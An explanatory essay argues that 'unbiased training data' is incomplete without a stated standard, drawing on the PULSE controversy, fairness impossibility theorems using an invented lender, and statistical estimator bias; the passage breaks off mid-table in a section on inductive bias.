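# Why there is no such thing as unbiased training data

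## What it means to call training data biased

Training data is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning (ML) model learns its behaviour. When a model serves some groups of people worse than others, people often blame biased data. In June 2020, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, argued publicly over this explanation. PULSE, a Duke University program that turns blurred photographs of faces into sharp ones, had turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the program made everyone look white because its training photographs mostly showed white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset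 bias." According to *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (Synced, 2020), she had argued in a conference talk that people understood datasets should be more diverse but stopped there, ignoring "social and structural problems". LeCun replied that he had never called data the only cause. In a thread that The Gradient reproduced, he listed five causes of societal bias (the data, the features designers choose, the model's architecture, its objective, and the way people deploy it), though he still held that data had become the primary one.

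LeCun and Gebru agreed on the facts more than their quarrel suggests. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) points to a 2019 paper, co-written by Gebru, that warns about models that "reproduce or amplify unwanted societal biases reflected in datasets". LeCun could have agreed with that warning. The quarrel came partly from the word "biased", which can describe four problems that need different remedies: a dataset leaves people out, it records them wrongly, it accurately records an unequal world, or a calculation goes wrong even though the records are good.

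### What a model takes from its data

A lender's training data might be a table with one row per past borrower, columns for income, employment and credit history, and a last column recording whether the borrower repaid. The last column holds the labels, which are the answers the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The trained model roughly gives the fraction of similar borrowers in the table who repaid. It learns about borrowers only from this table, so training can't correct the errors if the table leaves out a kind of person or labels them wrongly. Models that generate images train on examples without such a column and learn to produce new examples that resemble them.

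Data never determines the result alone, though. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) gives a simple example in which the true relation between two quantities is y = x², but the designer has chosen a model of the form y = Ax + B. Training finds the best A and B, but the predictions still lie on a straight line, however much data is used. Assumptions like this are called inductive bias, and every learning algorithm has some. LeCun said he was not talking about inductive bias. David Ha, a Google researcher, replied that the two are hard to separate, because researchers measure progress on biased data and the algorithms come to reflect it. PULSE supports his point to some extent. Its developers had tested it on a standard set of celebrity faces, almost 90% of them white, and it found a match for every one.

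PULSE is a good test of the wider dispute because its search method and its trained image generator can be examined separately. Many different sharp faces can shrink down to the same picture of 16 by 16 pixels. PULSE searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that shrinks down to the blurred input. The search itself involves no training, but researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained StyleGAN on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. VentureBeat reported that, besides getting Obama's face wrong, PULSE gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and turned Muhammad Ali into a white man.

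After the Obama image circulated, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) added a section to *PULSE* on where the problem came from. They searched a different region of StyleGAN's space and tried many more random starting points, but neither change seemed to have an effect. They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups, using 100 faces per group. It found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, a spread they did not think was the primary cause. The remaining candidate was StyleGAN, which produces white faces much more often than others. These tests largely rule out the search procedure, but they do not show whether the fault lay in the photographs StyleGAN was trained on or in how StyleGAN itself works.

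Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, ran an experiment that comes closer. (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, are the family of image generators that includes StyleGAN.) They trained a later version of StyleGAN on three sets of 12,000 faces: one 80% Black and 20% white, one half and half, and one 20% Black and 80% white. Annotators then labelled the perceived race of 1,000 generated faces from each. In all three cases, the generated mix matched the training mix to within sampling error, as LeCun's Senegal prediction implies, though on a smaller scale.

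But people who use these generators commonly apply truncation, a setting that draws samples closer to the average face, so that the pictures look better and vary less. In the generator trained on the Flickr portraits, strong truncation reduced the share of Black faces from 4% to zero. In the generator trained on mostly Black faces, it enlarged the Black majority. The training photographs set the original proportions, and a choice made after training made them more lopsided.

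Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, calls it "a surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Repairing the data is also demanding. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, which draws on Hooker's work, it requires knowing in advance which attributes are responsible for the harm and having complete and reliable labels for them.

Some unfairness involves no flawed data. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. Teacher hiring ran late, which left children at the end of the alphabet without teachers. Those whose surnames began with Z, who were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Every surname on the list was correct, and Stinson observes that fixing the dataset would have required changing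 the children's names.

### What the data is for

Annotators working for Maluleke and colleagues labeled 69% of a sample of the Flickr portraits as white and 4% as Black. Whether 4% is too low depends on whose faces the generator should represent. Maluleke and colleagues find it too low compared with the Black share of the world's population, but it might not be if the generator is meant to represent the portraits people post on Flickr.

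In statistics, the *estimand* is the quantity one wants to know. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, argues that every study should state its estimand in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. For a bank, the estimand might be the share of all its applicants who would repay a loan if they got one. An *estimator* is the rule that turns data into an estimate of that quantity, such as dividing the number of loans repaid by the number made. The estimand stays the same as new records change the estimate. If the bank had lent only to applicants it liked, this rule would estimate the share of those applicants who would repay, rather than the share of all applicants.

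The *target population* is the people, cases or texts about which someone wants to draw conclusions. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, distinguishes it from the source population, from which the sample is drawn. Psychologists may want to learn about the general public but recruit first-year psychology students, and their sample can represent the students perfectly but the public badly. A broader sample is not always better. Bulbulia points out that a study of what restorative justice does for victims of violent crime has no reason to include people who have never been victims of one.

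A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables with arrows for direct causal influence. In *A causal roadmap for generating high-quality real-world evidence*, a paper for medical researchers, Dang, Gruber and colleagues (2023) build one by writing down the treatment and the outcome, then adding whatever might affect them, including things that are hard to measure, such as a patient's access to healthcare. The graph shows their assumptions about how the data arose. Many of these assumptions are expressed by missing arrows, since leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct influence on another.

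A quantity is *identified* when only one value of it is consistent with the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a drug recovered exactly as often as patients who did not. The drug may do nothing, or it may work but have been given to the sickest patients. Both explanations fit the records, and would still fit if the hospital collected more records of the same kind, so the drug's effect is not identified. Now suppose the doctors also recorded how ill each patient was, and gave the drug to some patients and not others at every level of illness. If nothing else influenced both the prescription and the recovery, the effect is identified, because it can be estimated by comparing treated and untreated patients who were equally ill.

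*On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* lists three assumptions that suffice for estimating the causal effect of a treatment: the treatment is well defined, everyone in the population could have received it or gone without, and the groups are comparable after adjusting for their recorded differences. These suffice only if the sample is representative and there is no missing data or measurement error, which assumes away much of what people complain about when they call data biased.

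### Two gaps and four kinds of bias

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, call bias "a now overloaded word" and distinguish two kinds. *Statistical bias* is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement error. *Societal bias* is a gap between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be, so the data can be accurate and still show something objectionable.

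Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a lender that collects representative and accurate data on applicants' incomes. By definition, these data have no statistical bias. But if women were systematically paid less, the data reflect that pay gap, and a lender that relies on them may extend the gap to credit. Mitchell and colleagues then imagine a perfect measurement of crime. They argue that it would be free of statistical bias but not of normative bias, because crime rates reflect unequal social structures and because bias affects what a society defines as a crime.

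Bias, in its most neutral sense, is a departure from a standard. Both gaps fit that definition, but their standards differ in kind. When the standard is the world as it is, unbiased data is a coherent aim and sometimes a reachable one. A complete and accurate payroll, for example, is unbiased about what a firm pays its staff. The other standard is a view of how the world ought to be. Two people can agree on every number in a dataset and still disagree about whether it is biased in this sense, and collecting more data will not settle the disagreement.

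Mitchell and colleagues add in a footnote that bias in statistics generally refers to properties of an estimator, not of data. The distinction matters because the same records can give a sound estimate of one quantity and a skewed estimate of another. "Statistically biased data" is shorthand for data that would give systematically wrong results when a particular method is used to estimate a particular quantity.

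Other writers classify bias by its source. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, identify seven sources of harm across data collection, development and deployment. An older scheme by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum separates bias that already existed in society, bias from technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use. Stinson finds this scheme too coarse and applies it to Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps in the road and reported them so that a city could direct its repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so more reports came from them. The cause could be existing inequality, reliance on a certain kind of phone, or a wrong assumption about who would use the app. It is easier to say that the reports should match the bumps in all the city's streets, and do not, than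 to say which cause is responsible.

Sorted that way, by what one compares with what, four things go by the name of bias:

- Estimator bias is the average of an estimator's results over repeated samples, minus the true value.
- Selection bias is distortion that arises because entry into the data depends on things related to what one is estimating.
- Measurement error is the difference between what someone recorded and the construct it stands for, a construct being a thing one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as creditworthiness.
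- A normative disparity is a real difference between groups, correctly recorded, that someone judges unjust or unfit to act on.

In Mitchell and colleagues' account, the statistical gap consists of selection bias and measurement error, and the societal gap consists of normative disparities. Someone can object to a normative disparity without claiming that the data were recorded incorrectly. Mitchell and colleagues discuss estimator bias in a footnote.

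### An invented lender

An invented example makes it possible to hold the facts fixed while the data vary. A lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. If all of them got loans, 800 of the applicants in A and 700 of those in B would repay. Repayment is 90% likely for an applicant with a high income and 60% likely for one with a low income, and this holds in both groups. Two thirds of A and one third of B have high incomes. The figures agree with one another:

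- Group A: (2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 80%
- Group B: (1/3 × 90%) + (2/3 × 60%) = 70%

All this is true of the applicants, whatever ends up in the lender's records.

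## Bias as departure from a standard

Suppose a lender's income records exactly match the payslips of its 2,000 applicants. An auditor who checks the records against the payslips calls them unbiased, but a campaigner calls them biased because they differ from the incomes she thinks people ought to have.

### Kelly's account

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) gives a "norm-theoretic" account, on which bias involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A referee who makes mistakes at random is incompetent, but one whose mistakes keep favouring the home team is biased. In a review of the book, Kishore (2024) explains that "genuine" excludes norms that are merely conventional or statistical, and gives the example of an Uber driver who accepts every booking except those from Black women. The driver systematically departs from a moral norm against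 discrimination.

Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "biased" from a non-pejorative one. Calling a judge biased in the pejorative sense is a criticism, whereas a coin is biased in the non-pejorative sense just because it departs from the standard set by a fair coin, which lands heads half the time.

He suggests that both senses involve broken symmetry, a failure to treat like cases alike. A bent coin favours one side, and a biased admissions policy gives equally qualified applicants different chances because of their race. But cases are alike only in some respects, and a basketball team isn't biased when it hires better players over worse ones. So the demand for symmetry is incomplete until someone specifies which similarities matter.

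The definition has counterexamples. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard of correctness, but nobody would call that a bias. Kelly replies that he is offering what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which keeps what is theoretically important in a concept but may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer of *Bias* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Kelly departs too far from ordinary usage, and imagines a referee who always calls one kind of foul when he should call another, equally often against both teams. The referee breaks the rules systematically, yet he seems incompetent rather than biased. The symmetry idea fits this case better than the main definition does, because the referee treats the teams alike.

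### A looser definition

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) had already defined bias more simply, as "deviation from a standard". The standard can be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and they stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on the standard and on how the disparity came about.

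Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that this formula counts too much as bias. A crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from a standard of performance, but neither is a case of bias. They borrow Kelly's idea instead and define bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Their objection is right about ordinary usage, and it holds for data too, because a table full of random typing errors is inaccurate without being biased in any direction. But the disagreement is about which departures count as bias. All three definitions require a standard to compare the dataset with.

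### The argument

That common ground supports an argument with three premises:

1. Whether something is biased depends on the standard with which one compares it.
2. A dataset does not fix its own standard. Someone has to say which population it should represent, which construct its columns should record, and what people will use it for.
3. Reasonable standards conflict, so that data or a model that meets one must sometimes fail another.

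If the first two are true, "this data is unbiased" is incomplete without a standard, just as "this town is 40 miles away" is incomplete without a starting point. If the third is also true, nobody can promise data or models that are unbiased by every reasonable standard.

People who say that there is no such thing as unbiased data often move from the modest conclusion to the much stronger one that no data can meet any standard. The stronger conclusion is false, because the lender's records fully meet the auditor's standard.

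Danks and London support the second premise with the example of a self-driving car whose training data all come from Pittsburgh. If the car will be used only in Pittsburgh, the data may have no statistical bias. If it will be used throughout the United States, the same data are biased, because the car may learn local driving customs as though they were national ones. Even when a dataset is collected to meet a particular standard, that standard comes from the people who commissioned it, and later users may need a different one. A census is meant to count everyone in a country, but a company might reuse the figures to predict who will buy its products.

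They also give a case in which two standards conflict. Developers training an algorithm to help allocate healthcare may not want to preserve an unjust status quo, so they might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want rather than the one that exists. The data would then be biased by a statistical standard so that the algorithm could be unbiased by a moral one.

### Two tests of a fair prediction

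The best-known conflict arises even when everyone accepts the same facts and wants only accurate, even-handed predictions. It involves COMPAS, a program whose risk scores US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same fraction of defendants rated high risk in each group reoffended.

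Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, and that in these circumstances they had to be. Her proof rests on an identity that links four quantities. For the lender, with "will repay" as the positive prediction, they are:

- the base rate, p, which is the share of a group who would repay;
- the positive predictive value, PPV, which is the share who would repay among those the model predicts will repay;
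- the true positive rate, TPR, which is the share of would-be repayers whom the model predicts will repay;
- the false positive rate, FPR, which is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model wrongly predicts will repay.

In a group of N applicants, Np would repay, and the model correctly predicts this for N × p × TPR of them. For every correct prediction of repayment there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of defaulters whom the model wrongly clears. Dividing by the number of defaulters, N(1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

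FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only the base rate is left to vary, and the false positive rate has to vary with it. Suppose the lender has a model whose PPV and TPR are both 0.9 in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 700 |
| Would default | 200 | 300 |
| Model predicts repayment | 800 | 700 |
| Correct predictions of repayment | 720 | 630 |
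| Wrong predictions of repayment | 80 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 23.3% |

The model wrongly predicts repayment for 40% of A's defaulters but only 23.3% of B's, so a would-be defaulter has a much better chance of getting a loan in group A. This is true even though the same share of approved applicants repay in both groups, and the model approves the same share of repayers in each.

The lender could insist on equal error rates instead. Suppose a different model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% in each group. Its predictions of repayment are right 92.3% of the time for A and 87.5% for B, so approving an applicant from B is riskier, which gives the lender a reason to charge B's borrowers more.

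In the Florida data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, out of 6,150 defendants in total. If PPV and TPR were equal across the two groups, the formula shows that this difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Some critics argued that ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" too low. Chouldechova also found large gaps at the higher cutoff they preferred, and the formula shows why changing the cutoff could not remove the problem.

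### Why scores have the same problem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions. Calibration within groups requires, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7 turn out positive. Balance for the positive class requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who turn out negative.

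Suppose the lender knows only incomes, and gives every applicant with a high income a score of 0.9 and every applicant with a low income a score of 0.6. These scores exactly match the repayment rates given earlier for both groups, so they are calibrated. But applicants who would repay get an average score of 0.825 in group A and about 0.729 in group B, even though the lender never looked at anyone's group. Among applicants who would default, the average is 0.70 in A and about 0.633 in B.

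A short calculation shows why no cleverer score would help. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Suppose repayers average x in both groups and defaulters average y in both. Then:

- Group A: 0.8 = 0.8x + 0.2y
- Group B: 0.7 = 0.7x + 0.3y

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.1 = 0.1(x − y), so x − y = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone who repays must score 1 and everyone who defaults must score 0. All three conditions can hold only if the lender can predict perfectly who will repay.

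The other exception is equal base rates. The 0.1 on each side then becomes zero, and the equation no longer imposes a constraint. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two exceptions. Yes-or-no predictions allow one slightly wider exception. If nobody the model clears defaults, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the model misses many repayers.

In terms of Kelly's idea of symmetry, both sides want like cases treated alike, but they differ on which cases are alike. Calibration compares people with the same score, while the balance conditions compare people who eventually behave the same way. Both are natural comparisons, but the lender can see only the score when making the decision.

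### How much the theorems establish

These theorems are about predictions, but they also matter for training data. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to scores that people assign. If a column in a training set records loan officers' judgements of who is creditworthy, those judgements are subject to the same conflict. If the column is entirely accurate, as the lender's is, the conflict still appears in any imperfect model trained on it. Better data can reduce the conflict by making predictions more accurate, but can't remove it while the base rates differ and some errors remain.

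The theorems may overstate the practical difficulty. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities and found plenty of models that were approximately fair by supposedly incompatible measures. In the lender's example, the model with equal error rates has PPVs less than five percentage points apart, so a regulator who tolerated five points of difference would pass it on all three measures. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can come close to meeting the three conditions only if the case is close to equal base rates or perfect prediction. A wide gap in base rates therefore leaves less room for compromise.

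Other ways around the conflict require giving something up. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) replace calibration with a weaker condition, Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that when people change their behaviour in response to the algorithm, equal error rates and equal predictive value can hold together, but only if the algorithm attaches different rewards or penalties to the same classification in different groups, which moves the unequal treatment from the predictions to their consequences.

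*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a broader result: whenever two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite checklist of fairness criteria and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. This supports the third premise less than it first appears to, because the extra criterion is a mathematical function built to detect whatever difference remains, and it need not correspond to a complaint any reasonable person would make.

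A more serious challenge comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who denies that most of these criteria are requirements of fairness. In his example, as described in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a reply to him, people are each given a coin and the task is to predict who will get heads. Predicting from each coin's known chance of landing heads seems perfectly fair to everyone, yet such predictions can violate most of the statistical criteria, though not calibration. The reply accepts that the other criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system, but argues that they may be for some of the most widely used ones.

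The lender's income scores are much like Hedden's coins, since each applicant's score is exactly the chance of repayment that goes with their income. If Hedden is right, repayers in group B have no complaint about their lower average score, and this conflict between reasonable standards disappears. But I think the broader premise would still hold, because the conflict in the healthcare case is between an accurate picture of the world and a moral aim, and has nothing to do with error rates.

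### Truth and other privileged standards

Truth might seem the obvious standard for data. The philosopher Hudson and two of his critics, Heather Douglas and Kevin C. Elliott, largely agree on defining bias in relation to truth. For Douglas and Elliott, bias is "a systematic deviation from truth (or from accuracy)", and Hudson calls statistical reasoning biased when influenced by factors that make its conclusion less likely to be true.

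Truth works well as a standard once someone has asked a question. How Americans drive is a matter of fact, so whether the Pittsburgh data describe it correctly doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Estimator bias is a departure from this kind of standard. But every record from Pittsburgh can be true while the data mislead anyone who wants to know about the whole country, so people need more than truth to decide which question to ask. Truth did not settle the argument over COMPAS either, since ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures.

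If the norm against racial discrimination is "genuine" in Kelly's sense, binding everyone whether or not anyone mentions it, then a charge of racial bias seems complete without naming a standard. Often it is, in the sense that everybody knows which norm the speaker means. The first premise allows for this, since a standard can be relative to a question without being a matter of taste. Genuine norms can still conflict, and Kishore notes that, on Kelly's view, complying with one sometimes requires departing from another. Knowing how a pay gap arose may help people decide which norm applies to it, but whether causal analysis can supply the norm itself is a separate question.

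### Bias without a norm

Some philosophers reject the first premise's picture of bias. Antony (2022) defines bias as a bent or tendency, with "nothing normative" in the definition. She and Johnson defend a functional account, described in Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024), in which biases are assumptions that guide people and machines to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for instance, relies on the assumption that light comes from above to interpret shading as depth. This assumption is usually correct and very useful, so it is hard to see as a departure from a norm.

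Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, which helps it choose between hypotheses. Nobody should want a learner without one, because it would have no basis for predicting anything it had not already seen. But people who complain that a dataset is biased rarely mean bias in this sense. They mean that the data leads the model to conclusions it shouldn't reach, and that judgment requires a standard.

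In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense and argues that Kelly's distinction fails to protect Kelly's account from counterexamples. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that not every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. If Berker is right, Danks and London's neutral usage is misleading, because a reader who is told that accurate records are "biased" will reasonably hear an accusation. The argument from standards holds either way, since accusing data of bias requires a standard at least as much as describing it as biased does. Berker's criticism is still a good reason for writers to say whether they are reporting a difference or objecting to it.

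### Position instead of bias

If everything is biased by some standard, the word "bias" may seem useless. Johnson warns that applying it so widely could make the concept too heterogeneous to investigate, and Danks and London complain that it has "little coherent content" in public debate. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term.

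Naming the standard solves much of this problem. Nearly any dataset is biased in some sense, so a reader learns almost nothing from "The data is biased." A lender can check and act on a claim that names the standard, such as "Group B makes up half the applicants but a fifth of the records."

Murray-Rust and colleagues think this remedy often fails for language models. A law or a benchmark can supply an outside standard for a model that makes decisions about loans, but when someone chats with a model about politics or asks it for a story, there may be no decision to audit and no correct output to compare the answer with. They propose asking instead about a model's "positionality", a term from feminist theories of knowledge, which hold that people always know and speak from a particular social position. They describe a model's position as building up in layers, starting with the text it learned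 from, followed by later training, the instructions of the company that deploys it, and the conversation itself.

They consider the objection that a model has no life experience and can't be held responsible for what it says, so it has no position to speak from. They answer that people treat models as speakers, whether or not they really are, and give them more credit than they deserve. They also acknowledge that it is awkward to apply a concept developed by and for marginalised people to corporate products.

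The proposal is most useful where no one can agree on a neutral answer. Users can dispute a company's choice of values if it says which ones it trained a model to express, but not if it says only that the model is unbiased. But describing a model's position doesn't settle whether the model should hold it. One of the proposal's own examples is C4, a collection of web text whose filters were meant to remove harmful content but also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. This is a failure, and not merely a position, because the filters departed from one standard, what their makers intended, and perhaps from another, what those groups were owed.

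## Bias of an estimator

For an estimator, the standard is the true value of the estimand. If T is the estimate and θ is the true value, then

bias = E[T] − θ

E[T], the expectation of T, is the average of the estimates over every possible sample, weighted by each sample's probability. *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (Halmos, 1946) requires an unbiased estimator's expectation to equal the true value for every distribution under consideration. Without that condition, a lender that ignored its records and always answered "70%" would count as unbiased because it would be exactly right about group B in the invented example, even though it would be wrong about almost any other group.

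Suppose the lender draws ten applicants from group B at random, lends to all of them and reports the fraction who repay. Over many such samples the fraction averages 70%, so the rule is unbiased. Most individual samples still give the wrong figure, because exactly seven of the ten repay only about 27% of the time. If six repay, the lender's figure is ten points too low, but the error is due to chance rather than bias, since other samples err in the other direction. A sample in which exactly seven repay is also due to chance and is no more "unbiased" than the others.

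The same ten records can have different unbiased estimates, depending on how they were collected. Suppose a file contains ten loans, seven of them repaid, including the last. If the lender planned to make ten loans, the unbiased estimate of the repayment rate is 7/10. If it planned to keep lending until seven borrowers had repaid, dividing repaid loans by total loans gives an estimate that is too high on average, because the lender always stops on a success. The unbiased rule for that plan subtracts one from both numbers, which gives 6/9, or about 67%. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* traces this rule to J. B. S. Haldane in 1945. The file doesn't show which plan the lender followed, so "biased" and "unbiased" in this sense can only describe a rule for drawing samples and turning them into estimates, not a fixed dataset.

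### When zero bias is impossible or useless

Some quantities have no unbiased estimator at all. The odds of repayment, p/(1 − p), are an example. They are about 2.33 in group B, where p is 0.7. After ten loans, the lender knows how many borrowers repaid, so any estimator amounts to a list of eleven numbers, T(0) to T(10), one for each possible count. Its expectation is the sum, over k from 0 to 10, of

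T(k) × C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k borrowers out of ten. Multiplied out, this is a polynomial in p. It can never exceed the largest number on the list, whereas the odds grow without limit as p approaches 1: they are 99 when p is 0.99 and 999 when p is 0.999. No list of eleven numbers can therefore have the odds as its expectation for every p, and a longer list for a larger sample fails for the same reason.

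USC Dornsife's *Assignment 4* (2026) gives students the case of a single loan as a hint. With one loan, the expectation of any estimator T is T(0)(1 − p) + T(1)p, a straight line in p. The odds are a curve, so no estimator can be unbiased for them at every p. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Unbiased estimator*, Andrey Kolmogorov showed in 1950 that, in general, n yes-or-no trials allow unbiased estimation only of polynomials in p of degree n or less.

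That result assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance. In *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, Mendo (2024) drops this assumption and gets an unbiased estimate of the odds. For the lender, his method means lending until a set number of borrowers have repaid, which gives an unbiased estimate of p. The lender then starts a new batch and lends until a set number have defaulted, which gives an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 − p). Because the two batches are independent, the product of the estimates averages p/(1 − p). The method requires many loans. By Mendo's formulas, guaranteeing a typical error below 20% of the true odds would take about 122 loans on average in group B.

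Even when an unbiased estimator exists, it can be useless. Suppose the lender makes loans until the first repayment and then stops. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the only unbiased estimator of the repayment rate under this plan is 100% if the first borrower repays and 0% otherwise. For group B, the estimates average 70%, but each one is either 0% or 100%, far from the true rate.

An unbiased estimate can also become biased when it is converted to another scale, such as from variance to standard deviation. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose half of all applicants ask for $10,000 and half for $20,000. Every request is $5,000 from the mean, so the standard deviation is $5,000 and the variance is 25 million. The usual estimator of the variance adds up the squared distances from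 the sample's own mean and divides by one less than the sample size. With a sample of two applicants, it gives zero if they ask for the same amount and 50 million if they don't. Each happens half the time, so the estimates average 25 million, the true variance. But their square roots are $0 and about $7,070, which average about $3,540, well below the true standard deviation of $5,000. Taking a square root shrinks large values more than small ones, so an unbiased estimate of the variance gives an estimate of the standard deviation that is too low on average. A lender that wants an unbiased estimate of spread therefore has to specify whether it means the variance or the standard deviation.

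### Accepting bias to reduce error

Most people who use an estimate care about how far off it is likely to be, and bias is only part of that. The usual measure is the mean squared error, the average of (T − θ)². Write m for E[T] and split the error in two:

T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)². The first term averages to the variance of T. The middle term averages to zero, because T − m does. The last is the bias squared, so

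mean squared error = bias² + variance

For ten applicants from group B, the plain fraction has no bias, so its mean squared error equals its variance, 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021. Suppose the lender also knows that 75% of all its applicants would repay, and moves its estimate for group B halfway towards that figure. The new estimates average 72.5%, a bias of 0.025, but their variance is four times smaller, at 0.00525. The mean squared error is now 0.025² + 0.00525, or about 0.0059. Its square root, the typical error, falls from about 14 percentage points to about 8, so the biased estimator is the better one to use.

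It would not be better for every group:

| True repayment rate | Error of the plain fraction | Error after moving halfway to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0240 | 0.0366 |
| 70% (group B) | 0.0210 | 0.0059 |
| 80% (group A) | 0.0160 | 0.0046 |
| 95% | 0.0048 | 0.0112 |

The adjustment helps when the true rate is between roughly 48% and 91%, but the lender can't be sure of that from ten loans. No estimator is best for every possible true rate. *Unbiased Estimation*, a set of SFU lecture notes, proves this starting from the fact that always answering "75%" gives zero error when the true rate is 75%. To be at least as good as every other estimator at every rate, an estimator would need zero error at all of them, which is impossible.

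With 252 applicants from group B, the two methods are equally accurate. With more applicants, the plain fraction is more accurate, because its variance keeps falling while the bias of the adjusted estimate stays at 0.025.

Machine-learning engineers make the same trade when they stop training early or limit a model's parameters. Waters and Honenberger caution that the bias helps only if it is in the right direction. If the lender had moved its estimate halfway to 30%, the error would have more than doubled, to about 0.045. They also caution that the bias has no value in itself, since a model with less bias and equally low variance would be better.

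On average, the adjustment makes group A look slightly riskier than it is and group B slightly safer, so a lender that used it to set interest rates would tend to overcharge A's borrowers and undercharge B's. Someone in group A might reasonably object to paying for the lender's gain in accuracy. The same bias in a rainfall estimate would wrong nobody, so the objection also needs a view of what borrowers owe one another.

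Causal graphs contribute little to these calculations. They help an analyst decide whether unlimited data of a given kind would reveal the quantity of interest, whereas the calculations concern how a rule behaves on a limited sample. For example, the standard deviation comes out too low in a sample of two because of the square root, not because of anything a causal graph could show. A graph starts to matter when the sample is no longer random, because the analyst then needs to know what determined who got into it.

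### Why every learner needs a bias

"Inductive bias" is different from the bias of an estimator, though people often confuse the two. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program cannot learn without inductive bias. As Waters and Honenberger recount, he used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Many rules fit any given set of examples equally well but give different results for new cases, so the examples alone can't determine which rule to use.

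Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the problem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Four possibilities remain for the other two:

| The two untried kinds | Mistakes if the learner predicts "not tasty" for both | Mistakes if it predicts "tasty" for both |
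|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 |

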